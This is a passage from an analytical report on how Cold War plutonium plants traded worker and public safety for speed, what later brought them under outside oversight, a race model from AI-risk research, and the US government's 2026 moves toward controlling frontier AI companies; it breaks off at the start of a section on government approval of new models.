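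Workers who stayed silent are even harder to find in the record. In 2015 toxic vapor from a Hanford waste tank made a crew of technicians ill. One of them, Abe Garza, reported it and was later diagnosed with occupational asthma and brain damage. Parshley writes that several colleagues who were new to the site did not report their exposure because they feared losing their jobs. They appear in the record only because Garza reported the incident.

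Workers also pass information to outsiders without becoming known as whistleblowers. In October 2017 the Energy Department announced that 31 workers had taken in small amounts of plutonium during a demolition accident at Hanford four months earlier. Carpenter said in *Delay in details of plutonium release at Hanford questioned* (Clouse, 2017) that news of such problems often comes from current employees. He has represented Hanford whistleblowers since 1986, so he is well placed to know, but he mostly meets people who have a complaint.

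Surveys could in principle reach everyone else, but only about 5% responded to one contractor's survey of how free its staff felt to raise concerns. Contractor officials told GAO that some low response rates reflected doubts about anonymity, so the people most afraid to speak probably did not answer.

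## Was the arms race the cause?

The arms race explains why both countries rushed to make their first plutonium, and some of the worst exposures happened in that rush. It explains much less of what came later. Both plants cut their most dangerous exposures while the race was going on, and some of the harm came from decisions that saved no time.

Race pressure means that the people in charge fear a rival may get there first, and so accept hazards they would otherwise reduce. Four other explanations compete with it. Managers may not have understood the hazard. Secrecy may have kept warnings from the people who needed them. No outside body had the power to stop the work, and the Soviet political system gave workers and villagers few ways to object.

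### The worst years

| Harm | Worst period | The race at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine releases | 1945, especially October | Germany surrendered in May and Japan in August; only the United States had a bomb |
| Sorting of reactor fuel at Mayak | Early 1949 | The Soviet Union had no bomb yet |
| The Green Run at Hanford | December 1949 | Three months after the first Soviet test |
| Doses to Mayak's workers | 1949–1951 | Before and after the first Soviet test |
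| Waste discharges into the Techa | March 1950 to November 1951 | After the first Soviet test |
| Explosion of Mayak's waste tank | September 1957 | Five days before the first Sputnik satellite |
| Criticality accidents in both countries | Around 1960 | Both countries were building missiles |

The fuel sorting at Mayak fits the arms-race explanation best. Discarding the uranium could have delayed the first Soviet bomb by years, and the officials who chose to save the uranium knew they were endangering the crew. The explanation also fits Hanford's short cooling times, but only until the war ended in August 1945, and half of that year's iodine was released afterward.

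Before the first bomb was built, each extra day that fuel spent in the cooling pool could delay the bomb by a day. Once plutonium was arriving steadily, longer cooling had almost no effect on the supply, so Hanford could cut its releases. This also explains why iodine releases did not return to their 1945 level after the Soviet test of 1949, even though the United States now had a real rival and was building more reactors.

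At Mayak's main plants, average doses fell by four-fifths between 1951 and about 1960, while the Soviet Union was building two more plutonium complexes in Siberia. Masks, better equipment and moving sick operators to other jobs did not slow production much. Politics may also have helped, as Stalin died in March 1953 and officials halved the annual dose limit that year. But the plant had already cut its discharges into the Techa by more than 99% in 1952.

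Some of the harm had nothing to do with the rush to make plutonium. In 1949 officials could have told the people of Metlino to stop drinking from the river without reducing plutonium production. Secrecy and indifference explain their silence better than haste does.

Ignorance explains some of the harm. Nobody at Hanford in 1945 understood how much iodine would reach children through milk, and nobody at Mayak had tested how aluminum would hold up in a reactor. But Mayak's managers knew that radiation doses had to be limited. Soviet rules already set a limit in 1948, and the average reactor worker at Mayak received three times that limit the next year.

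### Was there really a race?

The American project began as a race against Germany, but German leaders decided against a large bomb program in June 1942, nine months before the US Army took the land for Hanford. The program would have taken three or four years and used materials and labor Germany needed for other weapons.

American leaders did not know this at first. By late 1944 some of the scientists did, but only one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, resigned from Los Alamos because of it. The goal had become ending the war with Japan, which had no serious bomb program. So Hanford's managers were under a wartime deadline in 1945, but they weren't competing with another country to build the bomb first.

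American officials made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1957 the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and later wrote that his fear had been "based on illusion."

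Some people conclude from these cases that a country should find out whether its rival is racing before it starts racing itself. Otherwise it may hasten a dangerous technology needlessly and give the rival a reason to start. The scientists who feared a German bomb had good grounds at the time, since German chemists had discovered fission. A country can also underestimate its rival, as American experts did when they expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. The Soviet Union faced a real threat, because the United States had the bomb and had used it.

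Managers who believe they are in a race will cut corners even if they are wrong, so whether the rival was real matters less for explaining why people took the risks than for judging whether the risks were worth taking.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor program kept radiation doses low despite arms-race pressure, secrecy and weak outside oversight, which is evidence against blaming any one of them alone for the safety failures at the plutonium plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982. Its first submarine went to sea in January 1955, and its missile submarines became a central part of the American nuclear deterrent.

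Most of the radiation exposure came from overhauling reactors in shipyards. The figures below are from *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), converted to millisieverts. All three authors work for the program.

| Year | Average dose per shipyard worker (millisieverts) | Workers above 50 millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
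| 1965 | 5.6 | 525 |
| 1966 | 5.2 | 513 |
| 1967 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1970 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0.09 | 0 |

In 1951 the average at Mayak's main plants was 250 millisieverts, about 45 times the average in the Navy shipyards' worst year.

The Navy was also in a rush, and the number of ships in overhaul quadrupled between 1962 and 1966. In both 1965 and 1966, more than 500 shipyard workers received doses that would now be illegal. Federal rules at the time allowed 30 millisieverts a quarter, within a limit on the lifetime total. In 1967 the Navy's program adopted a limit of 50 millisieverts a year, seven years before the AEC did. That ended the highest doses almost at once, though by 1970 the average dose was nearly back at its peak. The average then fell steeply during the 1970s, even as the shipyards took on more work.

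#### The critics

In 1978 the Boston Globe reported research suggesting that radiation workers at the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine were dying of leukemia at five times the expected rate and of all cancers at twice the expected rate. Congress ordered a study by federal occupational health researchers, who found no such excess and identified errors in the original work. They did find more lung cancer among workers who had received over 10 millisieverts, but thought asbestos and welding fumes were the likely cause.

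A later federal study, based on only 34 leukemia cases, estimated that a typical worker's lifetime dose, about 10 millisieverts, raised the risk of dying of leukemia from 0.33% to 0.36%. A Johns Hopkins University study of 372,047 shipyard workers, published in 2022, found that radiation workers had slightly lower cancer death rates than their colleagues and the general public, but both groups of workers had more asbestos disease than normal. The shipyards evidently took much better care over radiation than over asbestos. Mueller and colleagues note that people understood the dangers of asbestos less well in the early years.

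Insiders also complained about the program's training reactors and laboratories. Two former instructors at the training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, made 17 allegations, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust (GAO, 1980). After further complaints about the Knolls laboratory in New York, GAO (1991) asked more than 4,000 employees there to come forward with information, and inspected the program's laboratories and training sites. The auditors found no basis for claims that conditions were unsafe, although past waste disposal had left contamination to clean up. They also found that the program had wrongly classified a few documents, including one about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine, and thought secrecy had added to public mistrust.

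#### Why it was different

The program was exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, though environmental agencies could inspect its sites. It had unusually strong internal oversight instead. Its field offices conducted 919 formal safety and environmental audits at the laboratories in three years. Headquarters engineers knew the work well enough to challenge contractors, and government representatives on site could stop a job. If one of these representatives shut down a training reactor for safety reasons, only the admiral in charge could approve restarting it.

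The program also had strong reasons to care about safety. Its crews lived beside the reactors, and the Navy could lose a warship in an accident. According to GAO, foreign governments let nuclear ships into their ports on the assurance that crews follow the same safe procedures there as at home. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) reports that the whole fleet and its bases discharged less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity into harbors in 2025.

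Part of the Navy's good record comes from having an easier job than the plutonium plants, which seriously weakens the comparison. A ship's reactor keeps nearly all its fission products sealed inside the fuel, whereas a plutonium plant dissolves the fuel. The Navy sent its used fuel to Idaho, where the Energy Department ran the plant that dissolved it. Even so, the Navy's program shows that an urgent and secret weapons project can set a stricter dose limit than the law requires.

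### The Windscale fire

Britain was trying to catch up with both superpowers when one of its plutonium reactors at Windscale, on England's northwest coast, caught fire on October 10, 1957. The operators had been reheating the graphite to release energy that builds up in it under radiation. According to Daxue Sun, they had done this several times before without serious trouble, and work on material for a megaton bomb had fed the fire. If so, the weapons program contributed to the accident.

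The authorities banned milk from a large area around the plant within days. That was a much better response than Hanford's neighbors got in 1945, partly because scientists by then understood the danger of iodine in milk.

Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, headed an inquiry that began a week after the fire. Hansard (1957), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that Frank Anderson asked for an independent committee. But one of Penney's colleagues on the inquiry was the deputy director of the Atomic Energy Authority's own research center, and two others were on its panel of consultants. They had good access. In nine days at Windscale, they interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

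Hansard records that on November 8 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament he wanted to give it "the fullest possible information." But he published a less technical version of Penney's report, and the government released the secret papers only in January 1988. *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), Learning on Screen's catalog entry for a news broadcast from the day of the release, says the papers revealed that Macmillan had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry.

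President Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to let Britain and the United States share nuclear secrets again, and Sun quotes Macmillan as also fearing that Penney's report might put this at risk. Macmillan decided to recall the copies of the report.

Neither motive had much to do with hiding weapons information from the Soviet Union. The arms race mattered indirectly, because Britain wanted American help to keep up, but an embarrassed government might have edited the report anyway. Britain's free press and Parliament ensured that the public quickly heard about the fire and the contaminated milk, but for thirty years neither could get the full account of what had gone wrong.

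### The same race in two countries

Hanford and Mayak made plutonium in similar ways and under similar pressure, so the differences between them suggest other causes. The largest difference was in how they treated workers. Hanford's health staff checked workers' film badges from the start, while no dose readings are available for the crews who sorted fuel by hand at Mayak.

The political system accounts for some of this. Mayak could use prisoners who had no way to refuse, while Hanford's operators could quit, and the Army worried that many would. But the Soviet Union was also much poorer and behind in the race, had just lost millions of people in the war, and had only one load of uranium. A richer dictatorship, or one that was ahead, might have treated its workers better, and comparing two plants cannot separate these causes.

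The political system made less difference to the plants' neighbors than one might expect. The two plants released similar amounts of iodine, and in both countries people waited about 40 years for the facts. An American who knew his job was dangerous could leave it, but a farmer who didn't know his milk was contaminated had no reason to protest or move away. Villagers on the Techa did fare far worse than people on the Columbia, partly because the Techa is a smaller river.

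Both governments let the agencies that made plutonium police their own safety. That probably made everything else worse, but it is hard to separate from the arms race, which helped keep outsiders away. A history published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lists the waning of the arms race among the pressures that brought more outside regulation, along with major accidents, especially Chernobyl, and the end of secrecy about the damage.

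### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how rivals trade safety for speed. The model was designed for AI, but it also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

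score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, regardless of the losers' precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

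Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and enmity is 1. One team has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2. The outcome depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But the team already has a 50% chance of winning, so this would also add half a point to its risk of disaster. It gains nothing.
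- If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice is a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one can see that it is only 0.4 behind. It can overtake by taking fewer precautions, unless the leader cuts its own safety to 0.4. At that point the weaker team would have to give up all its safety just to draw level. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

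The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Same as the first, but μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same as the first, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

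Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. A lower μ makes it more dangerous because skill then matters less to winning and cutting corners matters more. Increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the danger here.

Surprisingly, knowing every team's capability raises the danger on average. This is consistent with the lesson of the German bomb and the missile gap, because the effect in a particular case depends on what the leader learns. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts precautions, but one who learns that the rival is far behind can be more careful. Learning in 1943 that Germany had given up would have been good news of this kind. In the first row of the table, the gap is large enough for complete safety a quarter of the time. The average result also has exceptions. When both enmity and μ are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer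 than teams that know only their own.

The plutonium record partly fits the model. Shortening the cooling time at Hanford directly traded safety for speed, and the plant became safer while the United States had a large lead. The model would predict fewer precautions after the Soviet test closed the gap in 1949, but Hanford's routine iodine releases stayed low. The exception was the Green Run, which happened because the Air Force wanted to find out how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. The model does not account for harm done in getting such information.

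The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The Soviet Union lost the race to the first bomb in 1945 but hurried even more afterward, and its plant harmed thousands of people while the country was still behind.

The biggest mismatch between the model and the plutonium plants is in who gets hurt. In the model, a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing, so a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety. At Hanford and Mayak, the managers got their plutonium whether or not iodine reached a farmer's child or strontium reached a village. They could save money and trouble by putting other people at risk, even when no rival was close. The Navy was in a different position, because a reactor accident could have killed its own crews and closed foreign ports to its ships.

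## What made the plants answer to outsiders on safety?

For most of the Cold War, no outside body could order an American weapons plant to work more safely. That began to change in 1984, more through ordinary environmental law than through nuclear law. Russia passed laws to compensate Mayak's victims in the 1990s but later acted against people who helped them make claims.

### An agency that policed itself

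The AEC set Hanford's plutonium targets, paid the contractor that met them, wrote the radiation rules and judged whether the contractor had followed them. An AEC official who shut down a plant for repairs would have had to explain the lost production to his superiors. The contractors had little reason to press for more caution, because the government covered their costs and most of their legal liability.

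In the early 1970s critics attacked the same conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power, which the AEC both promoted and licensed. When Congress split up the agency in 1974, it gave civilian licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The critics' argument applied just as well to the weapons plants, but Congress did not put them under the commission. Federal workplace inspectors had no authority there either, because the 1970 workplace safety law exempts places where another federal agency enforces its own rules.

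The energy secretary still both runs and regulates the plants. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of slides by a DOE official, quotes the legal description of the secretary as their "operator and regulator".

### The ruling at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. In the 1950s and early 1960s it also used huge quantities of mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 DOE disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for roughly 1,000 metric tons of mercury.

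The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and another environmental group sued the energy secretary, Donald Hodel, under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. The act requires anyone who stores or dumps hazardous waste to have a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or an authorized state. It covers federal plants, except where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE argued that this exception applied to Y-12 because the Atomic Energy Act gave the department control of the plant.

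Judge Robert Taylor ruled against DOE in *LEAF v. Hodel* in April 1984. He saw no conflict in requiring a permit for ordinary chemical waste. He also found that Y-12 was violating the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit. National security was a weak objection because the waste law already let the president exempt a federal site when the country's paramount interest required it.

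DOE kept control of radioactive material. But much of the waste at weapons plants mixes radioactive material with hazardous chemicals, and in 1987 the department accepted that the waste law covered the chemicals. That gave states some legal authority over places like Hanford's tanks, which contain both.

### The raid and the cleanup agreement

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and EPA searched Rocky Flats for evidence of crimes involving hazardous waste. Plant officials had let the first agents in for what they thought was a briefing on a threat from environmental saboteurs.

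Prosecutors could not charge a federal department with a crime, so they charged its contractor, Rockwell, which pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten violations of the waste and water laws. They did not pursue the most alarming suspicion, that the plant had secretly run an officially shut incinerator at night. Members of the grand jury also wanted to indict individual employees of Rockwell and DOE, but the prosecutors refused. The judge released only an edited version of the jurors' report.

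The raid frightened other contractors, who now knew that following DOE's wishes would not protect them from prosecution. That summer Energy Secretary James Watkins began sending inspection teams to the rest of the weapons complex.

DOE had signed a cleanup agreement for Hanford with EPA and Washington State three weeks before the raid. It set out a 30-year program with deadlines the state could enforce. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal sites for past violations of the waste law, but Congress changed the law within six months so that they could.

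The cleanup has fallen far behind. By 2019 DOE expected it to last until 2100, according to the magazine VQR. Jeff Burright, a waste specialist at Oregon's energy department, told the magazine that DOE has a conflict of interest because it pays for the cleanup and also decides "how much is good enough." But the agreement limits that discretion. When DOE missed deadlines, Washington State went to court, and in 2016 a federal judge set new ones. One of those deadlines, extended several times, applied to the glass plant that started in October 2025.

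### Compensation for weapons workers

For decades DOE paid its contractors to fight workers who claimed that the plants had made them ill. In 2000 a government review concluded that workers at the plants had higher rates of several cancers, and the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, promised to stop fighting the workers' claims. Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act that October. Congress wrote in the act that the weapons program had put workers at risk without their knowledge or consent, because of "fears of adverse publicity, liability, and employee demands for hazardous duty pay." The fear of liability also appears in the AEC memos on lawsuits that ACHRE had found.

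A worker with a cancer caused by radiation gets $150,000 and free medical care for it, and survivors can claim if the worker has died. Since 2004, contractors' employees have also been able to claim up to $250,000 for illnesses caused by toxic substances.

To decide most cancer claims, federal scientists estimate the worker's dose from badge readings, urine tests and job records. They then calculate the probability that radiation caused the cancer:

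probability of causation = excess relative risk ÷ (1 + excess relative risk)

The worker qualifies if the probability that radiation caused his cancer is 50% or more, but the scientists calculate it from the upper end of the uncertainty range rather than the best estimate. For example, a man at Mayak with a plutonium dose of 0.2 gray to the lungs would have an excess relative risk of 0.7 at the best estimate of 3.5 per gray. His probability would be 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%, and he would get nothing. At 8.9 per gray, the upper end of the interval that allowed for dose errors, it would be 1.78 ÷ 2.78, or 64%, and he would qualify. The American program uses its own risk models and an even more generous limit, with only a 1% chance that the true value is higher.

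Some workers don't need a dose estimate. If the records are too poor to support one, the government can place everyone who did certain work in a "special exposure cohort." Members with any of 22 types of cancer qualify automatically, usually if they worked at least 250 days, so gaps in the government's records don't count against them. Many Hanford workers have qualified this way.

By the end of 2024 the program had paid more than $25 billion in compensation and medical bills. That total is not a measure of how many people the plants harmed, because the program by design pays many claims in which radiation was probably not the cause. Hanford's neighbors get nothing under the law. A separate 1990 law compensates uranium miners and people who lived downwind of bomb tests, but Congress did not add Hanford's downwinders even when it expanded that law in July 2025.

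### Mayak's victims and Nadezhda Kutepova

In 1993, Russia passed a law giving benefits to people exposed to radiation by the 1957 explosion and the discharges into the Techa. It based these benefits on those it gave Chernobyl victims. A new law replaced the first in 1998. The benefits included monthly payments, medical care and help with housing, but a reform in 2004 turned many of them into small cash sums.

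To qualify for benefits, people from the Techa villages generally needed an estimated lifetime dose above 70 millisieverts, with larger benefits above 350. Claims therefore depended on a dose estimate that villagers could hardly check, and on papers proving where their families had lived half a century earlier. Unlike American workers, Russian villagers do not get the benefit of the doubt about their dose.

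In 2005, Russian prosecutors also charged Mayak's director, Vitaly Sadovnikov, with violating environmental law over contaminated water that had reached the Techa in the early 2000s. A court ended the case the next year under an amnesty marking the centenary of Russia's parliament.

Nadezhda Kutepova grew up in Ozersk, where her grandmother had worked at the plant and her father had helped clean up after the 1957 explosion. She founded a group called Planet of Hopes around 2000 and took compensation cases to court for villagers, cleanup workers and their families. The group accepted money from American donors, including the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds.

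In April 2015 the justice ministry put Planet of Hopes on its list of "foreign agents," under a 2012 law covering groups that receive foreign money and engage in what officials consider political activity. A court fined the group for not having registered. State television then accused Kutepova of using American money for industrial espionage. The accusation relied on her funding, and her work was mostly lawsuits under Russia's own compensation laws. She feared a treason charge and fled to France with her children in July. She later received asylum there.

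The government also used the foreign-agent law against election monitors and human rights groups, so it was not singling out critics of Mayak. But few other lawyers in Ozersk were willing to take these cases, and the city's fence kept most outsiders from replacing her.

### A board that can only recommend

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. It is the only American body devoted to independent safety reviews of the weapons plants. Its five members are nuclear safety experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its engineers visit plants, attend meetings and check the calculations behind safety rules.

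When the board finds a serious problem, it can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it and produce a plan for carrying out whatever he accepts. If the danger is severe and immediate, the board also informs the president. The board cannot stop work or fine anyone, and Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* notes that DOE does not have to follow the board's advice.

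Energy secretaries nevertheless accepted the board's recommendations for about thirty years. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an older profile, reports that DOE had never formally rejected one. DOE later rejected a 2019 recommendation on tritium buildings at Savannah River. The board was worried about the radiation dose to nearby workers in a major accident, such as a fire after an earthquake.

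The board had more success at Los Alamos. In 2009 it warned that, in the worst case, an earthquake followed by a fire in PF-4, the laboratory's main plutonium building, could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 100 times DOE's guideline of 250 millisieverts. DOE accepted the board's recommendation, strengthened the building and reduced the amount of plutonium that a fire could reach.

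PF-4 also had lapses in criticality safety. In 2011 technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, which broke the spacing rules and could have started a chain reaction. The laboratory's director halted most plutonium work there in 2013 because of such lapses, and some of it did not resume for more than three years. The United States now depends on this building for new plutonium bomb cores, known as pits. In October 2024 the laboratory completed the first pit the government had accepted for the stockpile in more than a decade, and plans call for at least 30 a year.

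### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers left when his term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027. In the fall of 2026 the White House still had not nominated enough people to fill the seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

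The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year ended in January 2026. Lee and her staff can still write to the secretary, but he no longer has to answer publicly.

The staff also began losing access to information. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the secretary had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. A year later, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight denials in the first half of 2026 and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

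Most of the denials came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons plants. It shut the board's staff out of a regular call where its sites share safety lessons, and stopped sending them weekly reports from Y-12. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The staff also had to abandon a review there of electrical testers that are supposed to keep stray current out of nuclear explosives.

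Officials based some of these decisions on a March 10, 2026 memo from DOE's leadership. They argued that certain documents were internal drafts or covered buildings outside the board's authority. That may be right for some of them, because the board oversees only defense nuclear facilities, but it's a poor reason to withhold safety reviews of Pantex. The law requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to what it considers necessary. The board wrote to the secretary on April 29 asking for a plan by May 30, but he had not replied by July 10.

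The public also sees less of the board's work. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the board has stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it works with DOE on a review of sensitive information. In November 2026, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* was still reporting on the board's lack of access in Nevada.

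#### Pit production

The restrictions make it harder to judge safety at Los Alamos just as production grows. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, writes that the board sent DOE a report on PF-4 in October 2025. Two months earlier, the acting head of NNSA had set up a team to speed up pit production. The board says the team's charter covers reducing safety requirements, simplifying waste policy and reconsidering criticality controls. The board asked for the team's draft action plan by October 24 but still had not received it the following July. DOE has also completed a special study of pit production without giving the board a copy.

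None of this proves that PF-4 has become more dangerous. Some criticality rules may be needlessly strict, and NNSA may have good evidence for changing them, but the board can't check that evidence.

#### Radiation and safety rules

In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed a memo approving the removal of the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle from all DOE rules. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the change was described in the memo as urgent for private companies in the department's nuclear pilot programs. A week after Wright initialed the memo, a spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*).

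The confusion comes partly from the difference between orders and regulations. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) explains that DOE can change its internal orders without public comment but must publish proposed changes to federal regulations. NPR found that the department had already dropped ALARA from new orders for its test-reactor program and had shared those orders with companies before the public could see them. The main radiation rule for workers at weapons plants is a regulation, and ALARA would be removed from it only after a formal rulemaking, according to a passage of the memo in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections*. The board asked for a draft by December 2025 and had not received one by July.

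The American Nuclear Society argues that in practice ALARA has often meant reducing doses at any cost (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*). The complaint is fair where doses are already tiny. But ALARA has helped keep average doses well below the American limit, which is two and a half times the yearly average that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends, as McDermott points out. If DOE drops ALARA and keeps the limit, workers' doses could legally rise severalfold.

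In August 2026 DOE went further and revised the orders that govern daily work at its laboratories and weapons plants. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (DOE, 2026) says the changes remove outdated and duplicate requirements while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), DOE revised 46 orders and canceled four. The letter asks DOE's inspector general to find out whether contractors helped write the changes, and warns that the department is giving up standard reporting of injuries and accidents. Without that reporting, a rise in injuries would be harder to detect.

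The same month, DOE remade Hanford's citizen advisory board without the other parties' agreement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). People from the Northwest had advised the department and its regulators through that board for more than 30 years.

### Did oversight have to wait for the race to slacken?

The Arms Control Association argues that the government shielded the plants from oversight to maximize production, accepted reforms as the Cold War ended, and is now reversing them as it builds weapons again. The timing supports much of this argument. In February 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium," and the last reactors making plutonium for weapons shut down that year. Congress created the safety board a few months later.

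But Judge Taylor ruled on Y-12 in 1984, in the middle of President Reagan's military buildup and shortly after Hanford had restarted its PUREX plant. His decision did little to slow the weapons program, since Y-12 could keep working while it applied for permits. Chernobyl and the disclosures of 1986 added further pressure.

The raid on Rocky Flats disrupted the arms race. The plant was making cores for the W88, a new warhead for submarine missiles, and no other plant could replace it. DOE spent more than two years preparing to restart production. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Bush canceled the remaining W88s, leaving no reason to restart. Law enforcement had stopped the plant during the arms race, but it probably stayed closed because the race ended.

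The recent changes are harder to attribute to weapons production alone. The board noted that DOE was denying it access just as production was increasing considerably, and NNSA has called for a "culture of urgency" in making pits. But the ALARA memo was written for private reactor companies, and the test-reactor orders were meant to help meet a presidential deadline of July 4, 2026. The administration also wants less regulation in many fields that involve no rival.

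The safety board reports that DOE cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. DOE made very few plutonium cores during those years, so cooperating seldom delayed anything important. Washington State does not depend on DOE's goodwill at Hanford, because it can take DOE to court for missing a cleanup deadline, even if the safety board lacks a quorum.

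## How close is the US government to running frontier AI?

The United States had no nationalized AI project in early December 2026. Private companies own the leading models, employ the people who build them and choose what to build next. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that one of them, Anthropic, listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. But during the year the government held back new models made by two companies, and it threatened to force one of those companies to serve the military on the Pentagon's terms.

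### Forms of state control

| Form | What the government decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether a company may release a model | No law requires it, but the government has held back models from two companies |
| Compelled supply | Whom a company must serve, and on what terms | Threatened in February |
| Part ownership | Whatever its shares give it a vote on | Proposed in the Senate; officials have held early talks with companies |
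| Government-led consortium | What several companies build together, and who may use it | None |
| Government-run project | Everything, including goals, staffing and secrecy | None |

Hanford was a government-run project even though contractors employed its workers, because the government owned the plant and set its targets. A consortium would also count as a nationalized project, since officials would direct the work. Part ownership would count only if the government used its votes to run the company.

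### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened the company with two penalties. They could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, to use Anthropic's software without its consent. They could also declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the government needs the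 software enough to compel its supply, and the second implies that the software is too risky to buy.

The Pentagon chose the label. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results under two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer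 (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

The government could use the same reasoning against any supplier whose safety limits it dislikes, because every developer influences its models by training them, including when it trains them to refuse dangerous requests.

### Government approval of new models

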